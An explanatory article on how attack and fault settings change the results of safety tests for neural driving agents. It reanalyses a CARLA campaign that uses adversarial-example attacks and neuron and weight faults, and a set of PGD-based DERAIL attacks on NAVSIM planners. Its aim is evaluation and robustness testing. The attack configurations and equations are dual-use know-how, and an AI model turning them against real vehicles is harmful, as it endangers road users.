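# How attack and fault settings change the results of autonomous driving safety tests

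## What these tests inject and what they measure

An automated driving system steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle without a human at the controls, and much of its software now consists of neural networks trained on recorded driving. Engineers cannot tell from a network's parameters how it will behave when there is water on the camera lens, when a memory fault corrupts one of its values, or when someone has tampered with the image. Testers therefore create such conditions deliberately, mostly in simulation, and count the collisions that follow. The count depends on what they disturb, how strongly, when and for how long, and on how they score the drive.

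### The driving chain

*A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes the conventional driving system of a highly automated car as a chain of separate modules. Cameras, radar, lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) and satellite positioning supply the data. Localisation works out where the car is, perception finds signs and obstacles, and prediction estimates where the obstacles will go. Planning then produces a short trajectory, which control turns into steering, throttle and brake commands.

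Many systems also use fusion, which merges the output of several sensors into one list of objects, and tracking, which links the objects in one frame to those in earlier frames. With tracking, a pedestrian missed in a single image is not immediately removed from the list. The last stage is the vehicle itself, whose mass and tyres determine how quickly it changes speed after a command.

An end-to-end system replaces much of this with one learned function. In the narrowest sense of the term, a single network turns a camera image into a steering angle, but the term now covers more. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many current end-to-end systems keep detection, tracking and mapping inside them. They are still called end-to-end because their developers train all of these parts towards the final driving plan.

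A modular car has an object list between perception and planning, and a tester can delete a pedestrian from it. The parts of an end-to-end network exchange latent features instead, as Sahu, Hazra and colleagues note in *AD²* (2026). These are arrays of numbers with no fixed meaning to a human reader, so there may be no pedestrian to delete. Some networks do produce object lists during training, but Guan and colleagues observe that these outputs can disappear from the deployed version. Without an object list, the tester has to disturb the image, the network's internal values or the final command.

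### Faults, errors and failures

The vocabulary for these disturbances comes from dependable computing. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define three terms that people often mix up. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or presumed cause of an error. For example, a stuck bit in memory is a fault, the wrong number that a network then computes with is an error, and driving into a parked truck is a failure.

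A fault can stay dormant for a long time. Testers call an injected fault activated once it changes a value that the system then uses. Even then, the resulting error often causes no harm. Avižienis and colleagues list the reasons: the system has redundancy (sometimes by accident), it never needs the affected part of its state, or it overwrites that part in time. A driving system receives new camera frames many times a second, so it has many chances to overwrite a wrong value.

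When an error reaches a component's output, that component has failed, and its failure is a fault for the next component. The name for an event therefore depends on where one draws the system boundary. A missed pedestrian is a failure of the detector, a fault for the planner, and so far only an error for the car as a whole. Driving researchers call this a perception error, meaning the difference between what the system reports about its surroundings and what is there.

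The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues counts attacks as faults. It sorts faults by eight criteria, including whether a person caused the fault and whether that person meant harm, and it states that "a malicious external fault is an attack". An external fault, malicious or not, can do damage only through a vulnerability, which is itself an internal fault. They compare an intruder who exploits a software flaw to a physical disturbance that gets in through missing shielding.

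Random faults and deliberate attacks lead to a crash through the same steps, so one simulator can be used to test for both. But a cosmic ray flips a bit at random, whereas an attacker chooses which pixels to change and when. This difference matters for any probability a tester wants to report, because an attacker who adapts to the car does not draw from a stated distribution. One such probability is coverage, the probability that the system handles a fault safely given that a fault drawn from a stated distribution has occurred.

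### Injected faults and adversarial inputs

Fault injection means introducing faults on purpose and observing the result. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *AVFI*, built an early injector for driving, the Autonomous Vehicle Fault Injector. They attached it to CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban traffic, and to a network that had learned to drive by imitation from a single forward-facing camera. Their tool first selects a location for the fault and then injects it there. It offers four classes of fault:

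- Data faults alter sensor measurements, for instance by adding noise or water drops to the image.
- Hardware faults flip bits or hold them at one value.
- Timing faults delay, drop or reorder the messages between components.
- Machine-learning faults add noise to the network's weights.

In their preliminary results, traffic violations per kilometre rose markedly when they delayed the network's commands by up to 30 frames, or two seconds at the simulator's 15 frames per second. Those figures come from a 2018 driving agent, so they are weak evidence about current ones. Researchers still use the experiment's design, in which the same drives are run with and without the fault.

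A golden run is a drive with nothing injected. Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022), in *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, ran every configuration first without injection and then with it. They kept the random seed fixed so that the other vehicles and the pedestrians started from the same places. Driving agents sometimes crash even in golden runs, so a tester who ignores those crashes will attribute to the attack collisions that would have happened anyway. Because simulators also add some variation, the evaluation in *ReasonBreak* (2026), a set of attacks on driving models that reason in language, subtracts the deviation already present in the undisturbed run before attributing any to the attack.

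Attacks on a trained network usually use adversarial examples. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes these as inputs that stay similar to the original, by some measure of distance, but change the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. Making them for a model already in use is called evasion. An optimisation procedure typically adjusts the image step by step to increase an attack objective, and the perturbation budget, ε, caps the size of the change.

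An attacker's access to the system determines how they can search for an attack. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, while a black-box attacker with query access can submit inputs and see the resulting labels or confidence values. Researchers use "black-box" differently, so two tests with that label can assume attackers of quite different strength. Sahu and colleagues, for example, assume a black-box attacker who cannot query the driving system at all and has to prepare the attack on a substitute model or use fixed distortions.

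Attacks can also differ in how the disturbance gets into the image. A pixel perturbation alters the digital image after the camera has taken it, so the attacker must intercept the image between the camera and the computer. Piazzesi and colleagues concede that this would take severe physical hacking in a car with cabled sensors. An adversarial patch is a pattern placed on or near an object in the scene, where the camera photographs it. It requires no access to the car's electronics, but it has to keep working as distance, angle and light change. Patches are also harder to simulate, and Piazzesi and colleagues left them out because they would have had to edit the simulator's scenery.

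Other attacks physically interfere with the sensor. Sahu and colleagues cover sound waves that disrupt a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture, and electromagnetic interference that leaves coloured strips across it. They simulate both by distorting the image directly. An acoustic attack and a digital one therefore both appear in the simulator as altered pixels, and differ only in what the tester assumes about the attacker.

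### Open loop and closed loop

In an open-loop test, the system receives recorded data or other data that its decisions don't affect. In a closed-loop test, the simulator carries out each command and generates the next image from the car's new position. Open-loop testing is fast and repeatable, but as Zhong and colleagues note, a recording quickly becomes unrealistic once the car leaves the recorded path, and most attacks are meant to push the car off that path.

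*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores for the same planners in open-loop and closed-loop tests. Across seven planners, the distance between the planned and recorded paths had no significant rank correlation with the closed-loop driving score (−0.36). Scores from NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark that measures safety and progress, correlated much more strongly (0.90 across eight planners), although its collision component alone reached only 0.45. The sample was small, and all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on the collision component, which leaves little variation to correlate with closed-loop scores. The planners were also tested without attacks or faults. Still, Wang and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap arises because small deviations compound into failures, and this should be at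 least as much of a concern in attack tests.

Closed-loop results also need some caution. Guan and colleagues note that these results depend on the controller, the simulator's physics and chance events in traffic, which may not appear in a recording.

### What the tests count

"Collision" has more than one meaning in these tests. In the open-loop evaluation of *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026), it means that the car's predicted outline overlaps the outline of a recorded road user within the next 2.5 or 5 seconds, although no contact occurs. In the paper's closed-loop evaluation, the simulated car does make contact. Scoring stops at the first collision or departure from the road, so a run can contribute at most one crash. Other benchmarks count only at-fault collisions, a measure that *Closing the Loop* (2025) lists alongside progress and time to collision. Time to collision is the time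 left before impact if both parties maintain their current motion, and it captures near misses that a crash count omits.

Route completion is the percentage of the planned route that the car covers before the run ends. The CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving agents, combines it with an infraction penalty. In the version that Sahu and colleagues use, the penalty starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a coefficient: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a static object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for a stop sign. The driving score is then

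driving score = route completion × infraction penalty.

A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle scores 100 × 0.6 = 60. A car that stalls after 60 per cent of the route without hitting anything gets the same score, although the two results are very different for a safety test.

Planners with similar driving scores can behave differently. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, includes two planners whose closed-loop driving scores differ by only 0.02 on a scale from zero to one, although one drove more aggressively and the other committed fewer infractions. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses route completion together with separate rates for collisions, leaving the road, getting stuck and running out of time. These measures distinguish an attack that freezes the car from one that steers it off the road.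 The rules for slow driving also affect the score. Wang and colleagues cite a planner, Hydra-NeXt, that scores 65.89 under a protocol that includes a slow-driving penalty in the score, and 73.86 under one that reports slowness separately and relaxes the time limit.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet the attack's own criterion, which need not involve a crash. In *ReasonBreak*, an open-loop attack succeeds if any of the perturbations tried has the intended effect, so trying more can raise the rate but not lower it. The closed-loop criterion is stricter and requires the extra deviation, averaged over a continuous stretch of the drive, to exceed a threshold. The two rates should therefore not be compared directly.

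### One disturbance in a braking scene

Suppose a car with modular driving software approaches a crossing as a pedestrian steps onto it. In the golden run, the detector finds the pedestrian, the tracker confirms the detection over several frames, the planner produces a stopping trajectory, and the car stops before the crossing.

Now suppose the tester disturbs the camera image for part of the approach. The altered pixels enter the network, so the fault is active from the first disturbed frame. The detector may still find the pedestrian, in which case the error spreads no further. If the detector misses the pedestrian, there is a perception error, but the tracker may carry the pedestrian over from earlier frames, or the radar may still return an echo. If neither happens, the planner treats the road as empty and the car keeps its speed. This does no harm at first, since the car would not have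 braked yet. Then the disturbance ends, or the pedestrian fills enough of the image to be detected again, and the car brakes later and harder than it did in the golden run. Whether it stops in time depends on its speed, its distance from the pedestrian and the road surface.

If the car stops in time, the collision count stays at zero, but the time to collision shows how close the car came to hitting the pedestrian. An attack that counts as successful when the pedestrian disappears from the detector's output has succeeded whether or not the car stops. In an open-loop version of the scene, the recorded human driver brakes regardless of what the system decides, so the tester learns only that the planned path was wrong for some frames.

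A disturbance that makes a car crash can be harmless if it comes slightly earlier, when the car has time to recover, or slightly later, when the car is already braking. Making the disturbance last longer might still cause a crash, but this assumes an attacker who can sustain it for that long. A longer search for damaging pixels might also cause a crash, with the same car and the same limits on the attacker. A looser time limit can change the result from a failed route to a completed one if the car slowed down after the disturbance. When changing a setting changes the verdict, the tester needs to determine whether the difference reflects the car, the assumed attacker, or the test itself.

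## One driving agent under four attacks and three kinds of fault

Piazzesi and colleagues injected attacks and faults into the same driving agent in closed loop. They published their settings along with their counts, so readers can check how much of each result depends on the settings. The campaign dates from 2021 and the agent from 2019, so the collision rates do not describe current driving systems.

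### The agent and the drives

The agent is called Learning by Cheating, after the way its developers trained it. They first trained a network to drive with access to the simulator's true state, then trained a second network to imitate it using camera images instead. Piazzesi and colleagues tested the second network. At each simulation step it receives a forward-facing colour image of 384 × 160 pixels, the car's speed and a route command such as "turn left".

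The network consists of ResNet-34, a standard image-recognition network, followed by three more layers. It outputs waypoints, positions in the image that the car should drive through next. Ordinary code projects the waypoints onto the road, and a controller turns them into steering, throttle and braking. An altered image can therefore affect the car only by moving the waypoints.

The drives come from NoCrash, a benchmark for CARLA in which a car must drive from one point to another in traffic. The time limit is the time the trip would take at an average of 10 km/h. Piazzesi and colleagues changed the benchmark so that a run stops at the first collision. Every run therefore ends in an arrival, a collision or a timeout.

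The tests used two routes in each of two simulated towns. One route had a single right turn, and the other had several turns and crossings. The agent had trained in Town01 and had never seen Town02. Each run had 50 pedestrians and 15 or 20 other vehicles, in weather that ranged from clear noon to hard rain. Each condition had 120 runs, 30 on each route.

In the golden (baseline) runs, the car arrived 96 times, collided 19 times and timed out 5 times. Thirteen of the 19 collisions happened on the longer route in Town02, which made up a quarter of the drives. The other three routes had two collisions each.

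### What the attack settings control

The four attacks came from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library for testing and defending machine-learning models. Piazzesi and colleagues inserted the attack into the agent's control loop, between the camera and the network. It acted on every frame of every run, which assumes an attacker with permanent access to the camera feed. Each attack had a single configuration:

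| Attack | Access | Settings | Limit on the size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Iterative Method | White-box | ε = 0.2, step size 0.1, 20 iterations | ε, for each pixel value |
| NewtonFool | White-box | η = 0.01, 10 iterations | None set directly |
| HopSkipJump | Black-box | 10 iterations, 100 initial and at most 1,000 evaluations, Euclidean distance | None; the search tries to shrink the change |
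| Spatial Transformation | Black-box | Shift up to 80% of the image size, rotation up to 160°, one shift and one rotation to try | Maximum shift and rotation |

The Basic Iterative Method repeatedly moves every pixel value in the direction that increases the model's loss:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L)).

Here α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and the clip operation keeps every pixel value within ε of the original. With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, a pixel can reach its limit in two steps. The other 18 iterations can improve the pattern but cannot change any pixel by more than ε. In such tests, ε is called an attacker limit, while the step size and the number of iterations are called search settings.

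NewtonFool has no ε. It tries to lower the network's score for the class it originally predicted, and η determines how aggressively it does so. At each step it aims to reduce the score by

δ = min(η‖x‖‖∇F‖, F − 1/K),

where F is the score, K is the number of classes and ‖x‖ is the length of the image, that is, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The change to the image has length δ/‖∇F‖. On an ordinary classifier each step therefore changes the image by at most about η‖x‖, or 1% of its length here, and ten steps change it by at most about 10%.

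As a rough calculation, suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 with a root-mean-square value of 0.5. The image has 384 × 160 × 3 = 184,320 values, so its length as a vector is about 215, and NewtonFool could move it by about 21. The Basic Iterative Method could move it by up to 0.2 × √184,320, or about 86. If the second attack causes more crashes, the reason may be a better algorithm or a disturbance about four times as large.

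HopSkipJump is even harder to place on a common scale. It starts with a large change that alters the predicted class, then searches for the smallest change that still does so, so the size of the final change can differ from frame to frame. Raising the maximum number of iterations may therefore produce a smaller disturbance and fewer collisions, whereas raising the same setting in the Basic Iterative Method usually makes the disturbance more damaging.

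All four attacks were designed for classifiers, which choose one label from a list. The driving network produces waypoint coordinates and has no classes. Piazzesi and colleagues wrapped it in the library's classifier interface to run the attacks, but they do not say which waypoint output counts as a class or when that class has changed. NewtonFool also expects class probabilities, and its limit of about 1% per step may not hold for coordinates.

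Because of this mismatch, an attack can meet its own criterion by changing which coordinate is largest, even if the path barely changes. It can also miss an image that would steer the car off the road, because the same coordinate is still the largest. The campaign therefore measured the effect of classifier attacks on a driving network. An attack designed for waypoints, such as one that maximizes sideways displacement, might have done more damage within the same budget.

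To integrate the attacks, Piazzesi and colleagues also had to change the agent. The library's attacks accept only an image, so the team rewrote the network's main function to read the speed and the route command from global variables. A tester who makes such a change should do the golden runs on the modified program with the attack switched off. Otherwise a bug in the modification could look like an effect of the attack.

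### Collisions under attack

Piazzesi and colleagues report counts without confidence intervals, so the table adds exact 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals. For k collisions in n runs, the lower end is the collision probability at which k or more collisions would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the probability at which k or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

| Condition | Collisions in 120 runs | Rate (95% interval) | Arrivals | Timeouts | Red lights ignored |
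|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden runs | 19 | 15.8% (9.8–23.6) | 96 | 5 | 28 of 417 |
| Spatial Transformation | 18 | 15.0% (9.1–22.7) | 97 | 5 | 26 of 420 |
| HopSkipJump | 56 | 46.7% (37.5–56.0) | 62 | 2 | 162 of 339 |
| NewtonFool | 99 | 82.5% (74.5–88.8) | 20 | 1 | 156 of 227 |
| Basic Iterative Method | 120 | 100% (97.0–100) | 0 | 0 | None reached |

The intervals are calculated as if the runs were independent, and they apply only to this mixture of routes. But the fixed random seed gave all 30 repetitions of a route the same starting traffic. These repetitions provide less information about traffic in general than 30 different scenes would, so the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest.

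Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the increase under HopSkipJump, NewtonFool or the Basic Iterative Method, because the golden-run interval ends at 23.6% and the lowest of the three attack intervals begins at 37.5%. The campaign supports the claim that these configurations made this agent crash more often on these routes.

The videos show how the failures differed. Under HopSkipJump, the car generally followed its route, but the waypoints kept changing direction. It steered too little in some curves and left the road. Under NewtonFool, it had trouble staying in its lane. Under the Basic Iterative Method, it turned right immediately in every run and hit something beside the road.

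That last result is severe, but it gives little information about the effect of the settings. All 120 runs ended in a collision, so a stronger attack could not have increased the count, and we can't tell how many collisions a smaller ε, such as 0.02, would have caused. The car also crashed before it met any traffic situation of interest, so the runs don't show how it would behave at a crossing under a weaker attack.

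The red-light figures can mislead in the same way. Piazzesi and colleagues report zero red lights ignored under the Basic Iterative Method, compared with 28 in the golden runs, but only because the car never reached a traffic light. Dividing by the number of lights encountered avoids this mistake and shows the effects of other attacks more clearly. The share ignored rose from 7% in the golden runs to 48% under HopSkipJump and 69% under NewtonFool.

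The measured effect of HopSkipJump depends on the route. On the single-turn route in Town01, the agent had three collisions in 30 runs under attack and two in the golden runs, so a tester who used only this route would have concluded that the attack was harmless. On the single-turn route in Town02, collisions rose from two in the golden runs to 14 under attack. On the longer routes, they rose from two to 13 in Town01 and from 13 to 26 in Town02.

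The data fit the idea that the agent resists attacks better in the town where it trained, but the towns also differ in layout and number of vehicles, and there are only two routes in each. Testing the idea properly would require many routes in both towns, with the traffic held constant.

### Did Spatial Transformation change the image at all?

Spatial Transformation rotates and shifts the camera image. The configuration permitted a rotation of 160°, which turns the image almost upside down, and a shift of 80%, which leaves a fifth of the original width or height in view. The car still arrived 97 times, one more than in the golden runs, and ignored almost the same share of red lights, although these changes should make driving very difficult for a network that steers by the position of the road in the image. Piazzesi and colleagues describe the trajectory as very stable, with slightly different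 waypoints in some runs.

It is much more likely that the network rarely or never received a strongly transformed image than that the agent is robust to rotation and shifting.

The library's documentation makes this plausible. According to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* reference, the attack runs a grid search over combinations of shifts and rotations to find the most effective one. The settings for maximum shift and rotation define how far the grid extends, and separate settings define how many shifts and rotations to try. Piazzesi and colleagues set both of those numbers to one, so the attack hardly searched the huge range it was allowed.

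The documentation does not specify where a single grid point lies, or what the attack returns when no combination changes the predicted class. If the only point was a rotation and shift of zero, the image stayed the same. If the point was extreme but did not change what the library treated as the class, the attack may have returned the original image. Either explanation fits the results better than the car driving normally with an upside-down camera image.

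An earlier suite provides some evidence that Spatial Transformation could have an effect. Piazzesi published its results with the code for his bachelor's thesis. Each condition had 12 runs. All 12 golden runs arrived, while under the attack seven arrived, four collided and one timed out. The suite used version 1.2.0 of the library, and the published results do not include the attack's settings, so the difference from the later campaign could come from the settings, the software version or the routes. The difference between the attacked and golden runs could also be luck, since chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as four collisions against none about 9% of the time.

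A tester can check how much an attack changed the images by saving each frame before and after the attack and measuring the difference. This check is simpler than finding out whether an optimised attack has converged, and it should come first. Piazzesi and colleagues reviewed videos of the drives but do not report how much the images changed. Without that measurement, 18 collisions in 120 runs cannot count as evidence that the agent withstands the attack.

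Even if the image did change, the comparison with the golden runs would not rule out a moderate effect. The observed difference in collision rate is less than one percentage point, but its approximate 95% interval runs from 10 points lower to 8 points higher.

### Faults inside the network

Piazzesi and colleagues created the faults with PyTorchFI, a tool that changes values inside a neural network while it runs. The tester chooses the locations and a rule for the new values. As each layer finishes its calculation, the tool overwrites the values at any chosen locations in that layer.

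The tests used three kinds of fault. The first replaces the output of one randomly chosen neuron in the whole network, the second does this to one neuron in every convolutional layer, and the third changes a single weight, a parameter set in training. In each case the fault-injection tool, PyTorchFI, draws the new value at random from a range that the tester sets. Its default range for neurons is −1 to 1, but the tests used ranges as wide as ±10,000.

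Every setting had 20 runs, five on each of four routes:

| Fault | Range of injected values | Collisions in 20 runs | Rate (95% interval) | Arrivals | Red lights ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | ±1,000 | 16 | 80% (56.3–94.3) | 4 | 10 of 37 |
| One neuron | ±10,000 | 20 | 100% (83.2–100) | 0 | 6 of 10 |
| One neuron per layer | ±50 | 14 | 70% (45.7–88.1) | 5 | 21 of 36 |
| One neuron per layer | ±100 | 20 | 100% (83.2–100) | 0 | 15 of 22 |
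| One weight | ±1,000 | 3 | 15% (3.2–37.9) | 16 | 3 of 73 |
| One weight | ±10,000 | 4 | 20% (5.7–43.7) | 16 | 4 of 72 |

With only 20 runs, the intervals are wide. Piazzesi and colleagues conclude that the car becomes more unstable as the range grows, and the neuron results fit this conclusion. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance would produce a split at least this uneven, gives p = 0.02 for the rise from 14 to 20 collisions, but p = 0.11 for the rise from 16 to 20. For single weights, the range grew tenfold and collisions rose from three to four, which is no evidence of a trend.

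The fault tables also lack a baseline with the same route names. The golden runs used Town01-v1, Town01-v2, Town02-v1 and Town02-v2, whereas the fault tables list v3 and v4 in each town. Piazzesi and colleagues write that they repeated the golden-run drives with injection, so the new names may refer to the same routes. The average number of traffic lights is consistent with this, at about 3.5 per golden run and 3.6 per run with a weight fault, but doesn't prove it. The route matters because golden-run collision rates ranged from 2 in 30 to 13 in 30 depending on which one was driven.

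This problem is minor for the neuron faults, since 20 collisions in 20 runs is far above the worst golden-run rate. But the conclusion about the weight faults depends on it. A rate of 15% or 20% is close to the overall golden-run rate of 15.8%, but it could be a real increase if the v3 and v4 routes were easy.

Piazzesi and colleagues suggest that weight faults had little effect because a network has a huge number of weights and does not use all of them for every input, so many faults may never have been activated. That may be part of the explanation, but a convolutional layer applies the same weight across the whole image, so a weight with a value in the thousands would normally disturb a large part of the layer's output. The videos did show unstable trajectories, which suggests that at least some of the faults had an effect, but the campaign did not record how many.

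The weight-fault results cover only some of the agent's weights. PyTorchFI's own function for choosing a random weight did not work with the agent, so Piazzesi and colleagues wrote a replacement. It chooses a kernel, one of the filters in a layer, by drawing a random number from 0 to 60, a range they found by trial and error. Later layers of ResNet-34 have up to 512 kernels, so most kernels in those layers could never receive a fault. The researchers also injected faults only into the ResNet-34 part of the agent, not into the three layers that follow it.

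It is also unclear how long each fault lasted. Piazzesi and colleagues call their faults persistent, but their example code makes the random choice inside the function that runs at every simulation step. Such code would pick a new neuron and a new value for each frame, so a run would contain hundreds of different brief faults rather than one lasting fault in a single neuron. The 20 collisions could come from a few especially harmful faults in each run, and a single permanent fault might cause fewer.

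### Comparing one disturbance with another

Piazzesi and colleagues rank faults in one neuron per layer as the most harmful, followed by faults in a single neuron and then in a single weight. Values of up to ±100 in one neuron per layer caused 20 collisions, while values ten times as large in a single neuron caused 16, which gives some support to the first part of that ranking. Neurons and weights are harder to compare, because a neuron's value is the output of a calculation and a weight is a factor within it. The same range of ±10,000 can therefore have very different effects further along the network.

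There is even less basis for comparing attacks with faults. The Basic Iterative Method at ε = 0.2 and a single-neuron fault at ±10,000 both led to a collision in every run, but that doesn't make them equally dangerous, because the tester chose both sizes and could have chosen others. Neither rate gives the probability of a crash on the road, which also depends on how often such a fault occurs or whether an attacker could get into a wired camera feed.

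The campaign showed, as Piazzesi and colleagues intended, that attacks and faults can make a learned driving agent fail and that open-source tools are enough to study this. They did not claim to have measured the agent's general robustness. Among the limitations, they call the input parameters essential and write that "different configurations would clearly lead to significantly different results".

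## Choosing attack settings and checking that the attack was strong enough

Piazzesi and colleagues tested one configuration of each attack, so a low collision count could mean that the agent resisted the attack or that the attack was badly set up. To tell which is true, a tester has to separate the settings that describe the attacker from those that describe the tester's search.

### Attacker limits and search settings

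An evaluation starts with a threat model, which Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The perturbation budget ε is one of the capabilities. For a given budget, a common measure of robustness is the worst-case loss:

E[ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum taken over all x′ for which D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

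Here x is the original input, x′ is an altered one, and D is the distance between them. L is the loss of the model f when the correct output is y, and E is the average over inputs. Testers usually can't compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so they search for a damaging input instead. The worst one they find gives a lower bound on the harm possible within the budget.

If collisions rise as ε rises, the driving system is more vulnerable to an attacker who can make larger changes. If collisions rise with the number of iterations while ε stays fixed, the system and the attacker are unchanged, and the shorter search missed damaging inputs that the attacker could already have used.

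The limits on an attacker also include access to the model, the choice of camera, and whether the attacker can compute a new perturbation for each image. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* assumes an attacker who can obtain gradients from the driving network's Transformer backbone but does not know the rest of the network. Its budgets apply to the internal variables of an image generator, so they cannot be compared with an ε that limits changes to pixels.

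Some settings can be either a limit on the attacker or part of the tester's search method. The number of iterations is an attacker limit when the attacker must compute each perturbation while the car is moving, because they have only a fraction of a second per frame. An attacker who prepares a perturbation in advance can run as many iterations as they like, so the number only reflects how hard the tester searched. The attacker's goal may be to cause a collision, but the tester chooses the formula that guides the search towards collisions.

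### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is a standard way to search within a budget. It starts with a perturbation δ, often zero or random, and updates it repeatedly:

δₜ₊₁ = Π[ δₜ + α · sign(∇L(x + δₜ)) ].

This is the Basic Iterative Method update from the CARLA campaign, with the same step size α, except that L can be any attack objective, not only the model's loss. The projection Π replaces the clip operation and keeps every value within ε of the original image. Despite the word "descent", the search here tries to increase L.

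A budget of 8/255 allows each colour value to change by up to 8 brightness levels, about 3% of the range. With a step size α of 2/255, reaching that limit takes four steps in the same direction. If the tester raises the budget to 32/255 but keeps the same α, reaching the limit takes 16 such steps, and a search of 20 iterations may end before it has used much of the added budget. The step size and number of iterations therefore need to increase with the budget.

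If the search gets stuck, it can help to restart it from another random starting point and keep the worst result across all runs. Some objectives also require the search to start from a nonzero perturbation. For example, an attack designed to move the network's internal features away from their original values has no useful gradient at zero perturbation, because the two sets of features are identical there.

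### The DERAIL tests

*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, June 2026) presented an attack called DERAIL and varied several of these settings. It tested four planners on NAVSIM, the open-loop benchmark built from recorded drives. Each planner uses the camera images to score a fixed set of candidate trajectories, then selects the one with the highest score. DiffusionDrive has 20 candidates, which it also refines. GTRS-DP has 4,096, GTRS-Aug 8,192 and GTRS-Dense 16,384.

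DERAIL alters the image so that an unsafe candidate trajectory gets the highest score. Its objective is a weighted sum of three terms. One rewards driving far forward with little sideways correction, another rewards drifting sideways, and the third rewards slow progress with abrupt changes of speed. All three terms depend only on the planned trajectory, so the search doesn't require the positions of other road users.

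By default, the attacker knows the whole model and changes only the front camera image. The search uses ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and 20 iterations, and starts from zero perturbation.

A simulated car follows the planned trajectory, so Bouzidi and colleagues describe the scoring as closed-loop. But the planner never receives a new image from the car's changed position, and NAVSIM's traffic is non-reactive, so other road users follow their recorded paths even if the car is about to hit them. A collision means that one plan, followed to its end, would have hit a road user who did nothing to avoid it. These collision rates are useful for comparing settings, but they do not predict how often an attacked car would crash.

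### Changing the budget and the number of iterations

Bouzidi and colleagues varied the number of iterations and the budget separately, using GTRS-Aug:

| Budget ε | Iterations | Collision rate | Equivalent out of 79 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 5 | 31.65% | 25 |
| 8/255 | 10 | 44.30% | 35 |
| 8/255 | 20 | 50.63% | 40 |
| 8/255 | 25 | 51.90% | 41 |
| 8/255 | 50 | 60.76% | 48 |
| 2/255 | 20 | 30.38% | 24 |
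| 4/255 | 20 | 44.94% | 35.5 |
| 16/255 | 20 | 54.43% | 43 |
| 32/255 | 20 | 54.43% | 43 |

The last column is inferred from the percentages, which all fit a sample of 79 scenes. The half in that column suggests that the scorer gives some collisions half weight, although Bouzidi and colleagues describe the collision indicator as all-or-nothing. NAVSIM's test set has an estimated 3,000 to 5,000 usable scenes, so this part of the study used a small share of it. Each scene accounts for 1.3 percentage points, and the rise between 8/255 and 16/255 comes from three scenes.

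Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that the collision objective saturates at moderate perturbation budgets, and they recommend 20 iterations with ε = 8/255. Their own figures contradict the claim of saturation. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so the worst case at 16/255 must be at least as bad. With 50 iterations, the search found collisions in 60.76% of scenes at 8/255 but only 54.43% at 16/255. If both sweeps used the same 79 scenes, collisions were possible in at least 60.76% of them at 16/255, and the search missed at least five. The curve flattens because of the search, which kept the same step size and number of iterations as the budget grew.

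At 8/255, going from 25 to 50 iterations added seven scenes, so a longer search might well have found more. The 60.76% result is therefore a minimum for these scenes under this threat, and it sets no upper limit.

Another result in the study also suggests an unfinished search. Bouzidi and colleagues compared perturbations made separately for each frame with a universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every frame. The per-frame attack should do at least as much damage at the same budget, because it could always use the universal pattern. On GTRS-DP, however, the universal pattern lowered the driving score by 75.60% and the per-frame attack by 73.77%. The car also left the road in 68.87% of scenes under the universal pattern, compared with 51.71% under the per-frame attack. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that GTRS-DP has a weakness that carries over well between frames, which may be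 true but does not explain why the less restricted attack did worse.

### Why the same settings gave different results

GTRS-Aug's collision rate differs between experiments that appear to use the same default attack: 45.04% in the main comparison, 44.64% in the camera comparison, 50.63% in the budget sweep and 60.76% in a test of the three objective terms.

Part of the spread in results comes from differences in the scenes tested. The main comparison uses about half of the 136 driving logs (continuous recordings) and averages the results by log, so a short log counts as much as a long one. The camera comparison seems to use only ten logs. Even with no attack, GTRS-Aug's collision rate is 9.51% in the main comparison and 13.78% in the camera comparison.

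The choice of scenes does not so easily explain the gap between 50.63% and 60.76%, because both figures match whole numbers of scenes out of 79. GTRS-Aug also left the road in 34 scenes in the budget sweep, compared with 23 in the test of the objective terms. Bouzidi and colleagues do not explain the difference. The search starts from zero rather than a random point, so chance is an unlikely cause. Different weights on the three terms could have produced more collisions and fewer road departures, but that is a guess. While the difference remains unexplained, it is safer to compare figures within each test than across the two.

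### Changing the attack objective

The main comparison pits DERAIL against three other attacks with the same budget and number of iterations. Untargeted PGD increases the planner's training loss. The encoder attack changes the internal features that the network extracts from the image. DP-Attacker, which comes from research on robot arms, increases the loss that a diffusion model has during training. The table gives collision rates:

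| Planner | No attack | Encoder attack | Untargeted PGD | DP-Attacker | DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.99% | 1.02% | 9.14% | 21.01% | 38.42% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.28% | 15.98% | 29.80% | 17.87% | 50.65% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.51% | 11.19% | 30.72% | 30.83% | 45.04% |
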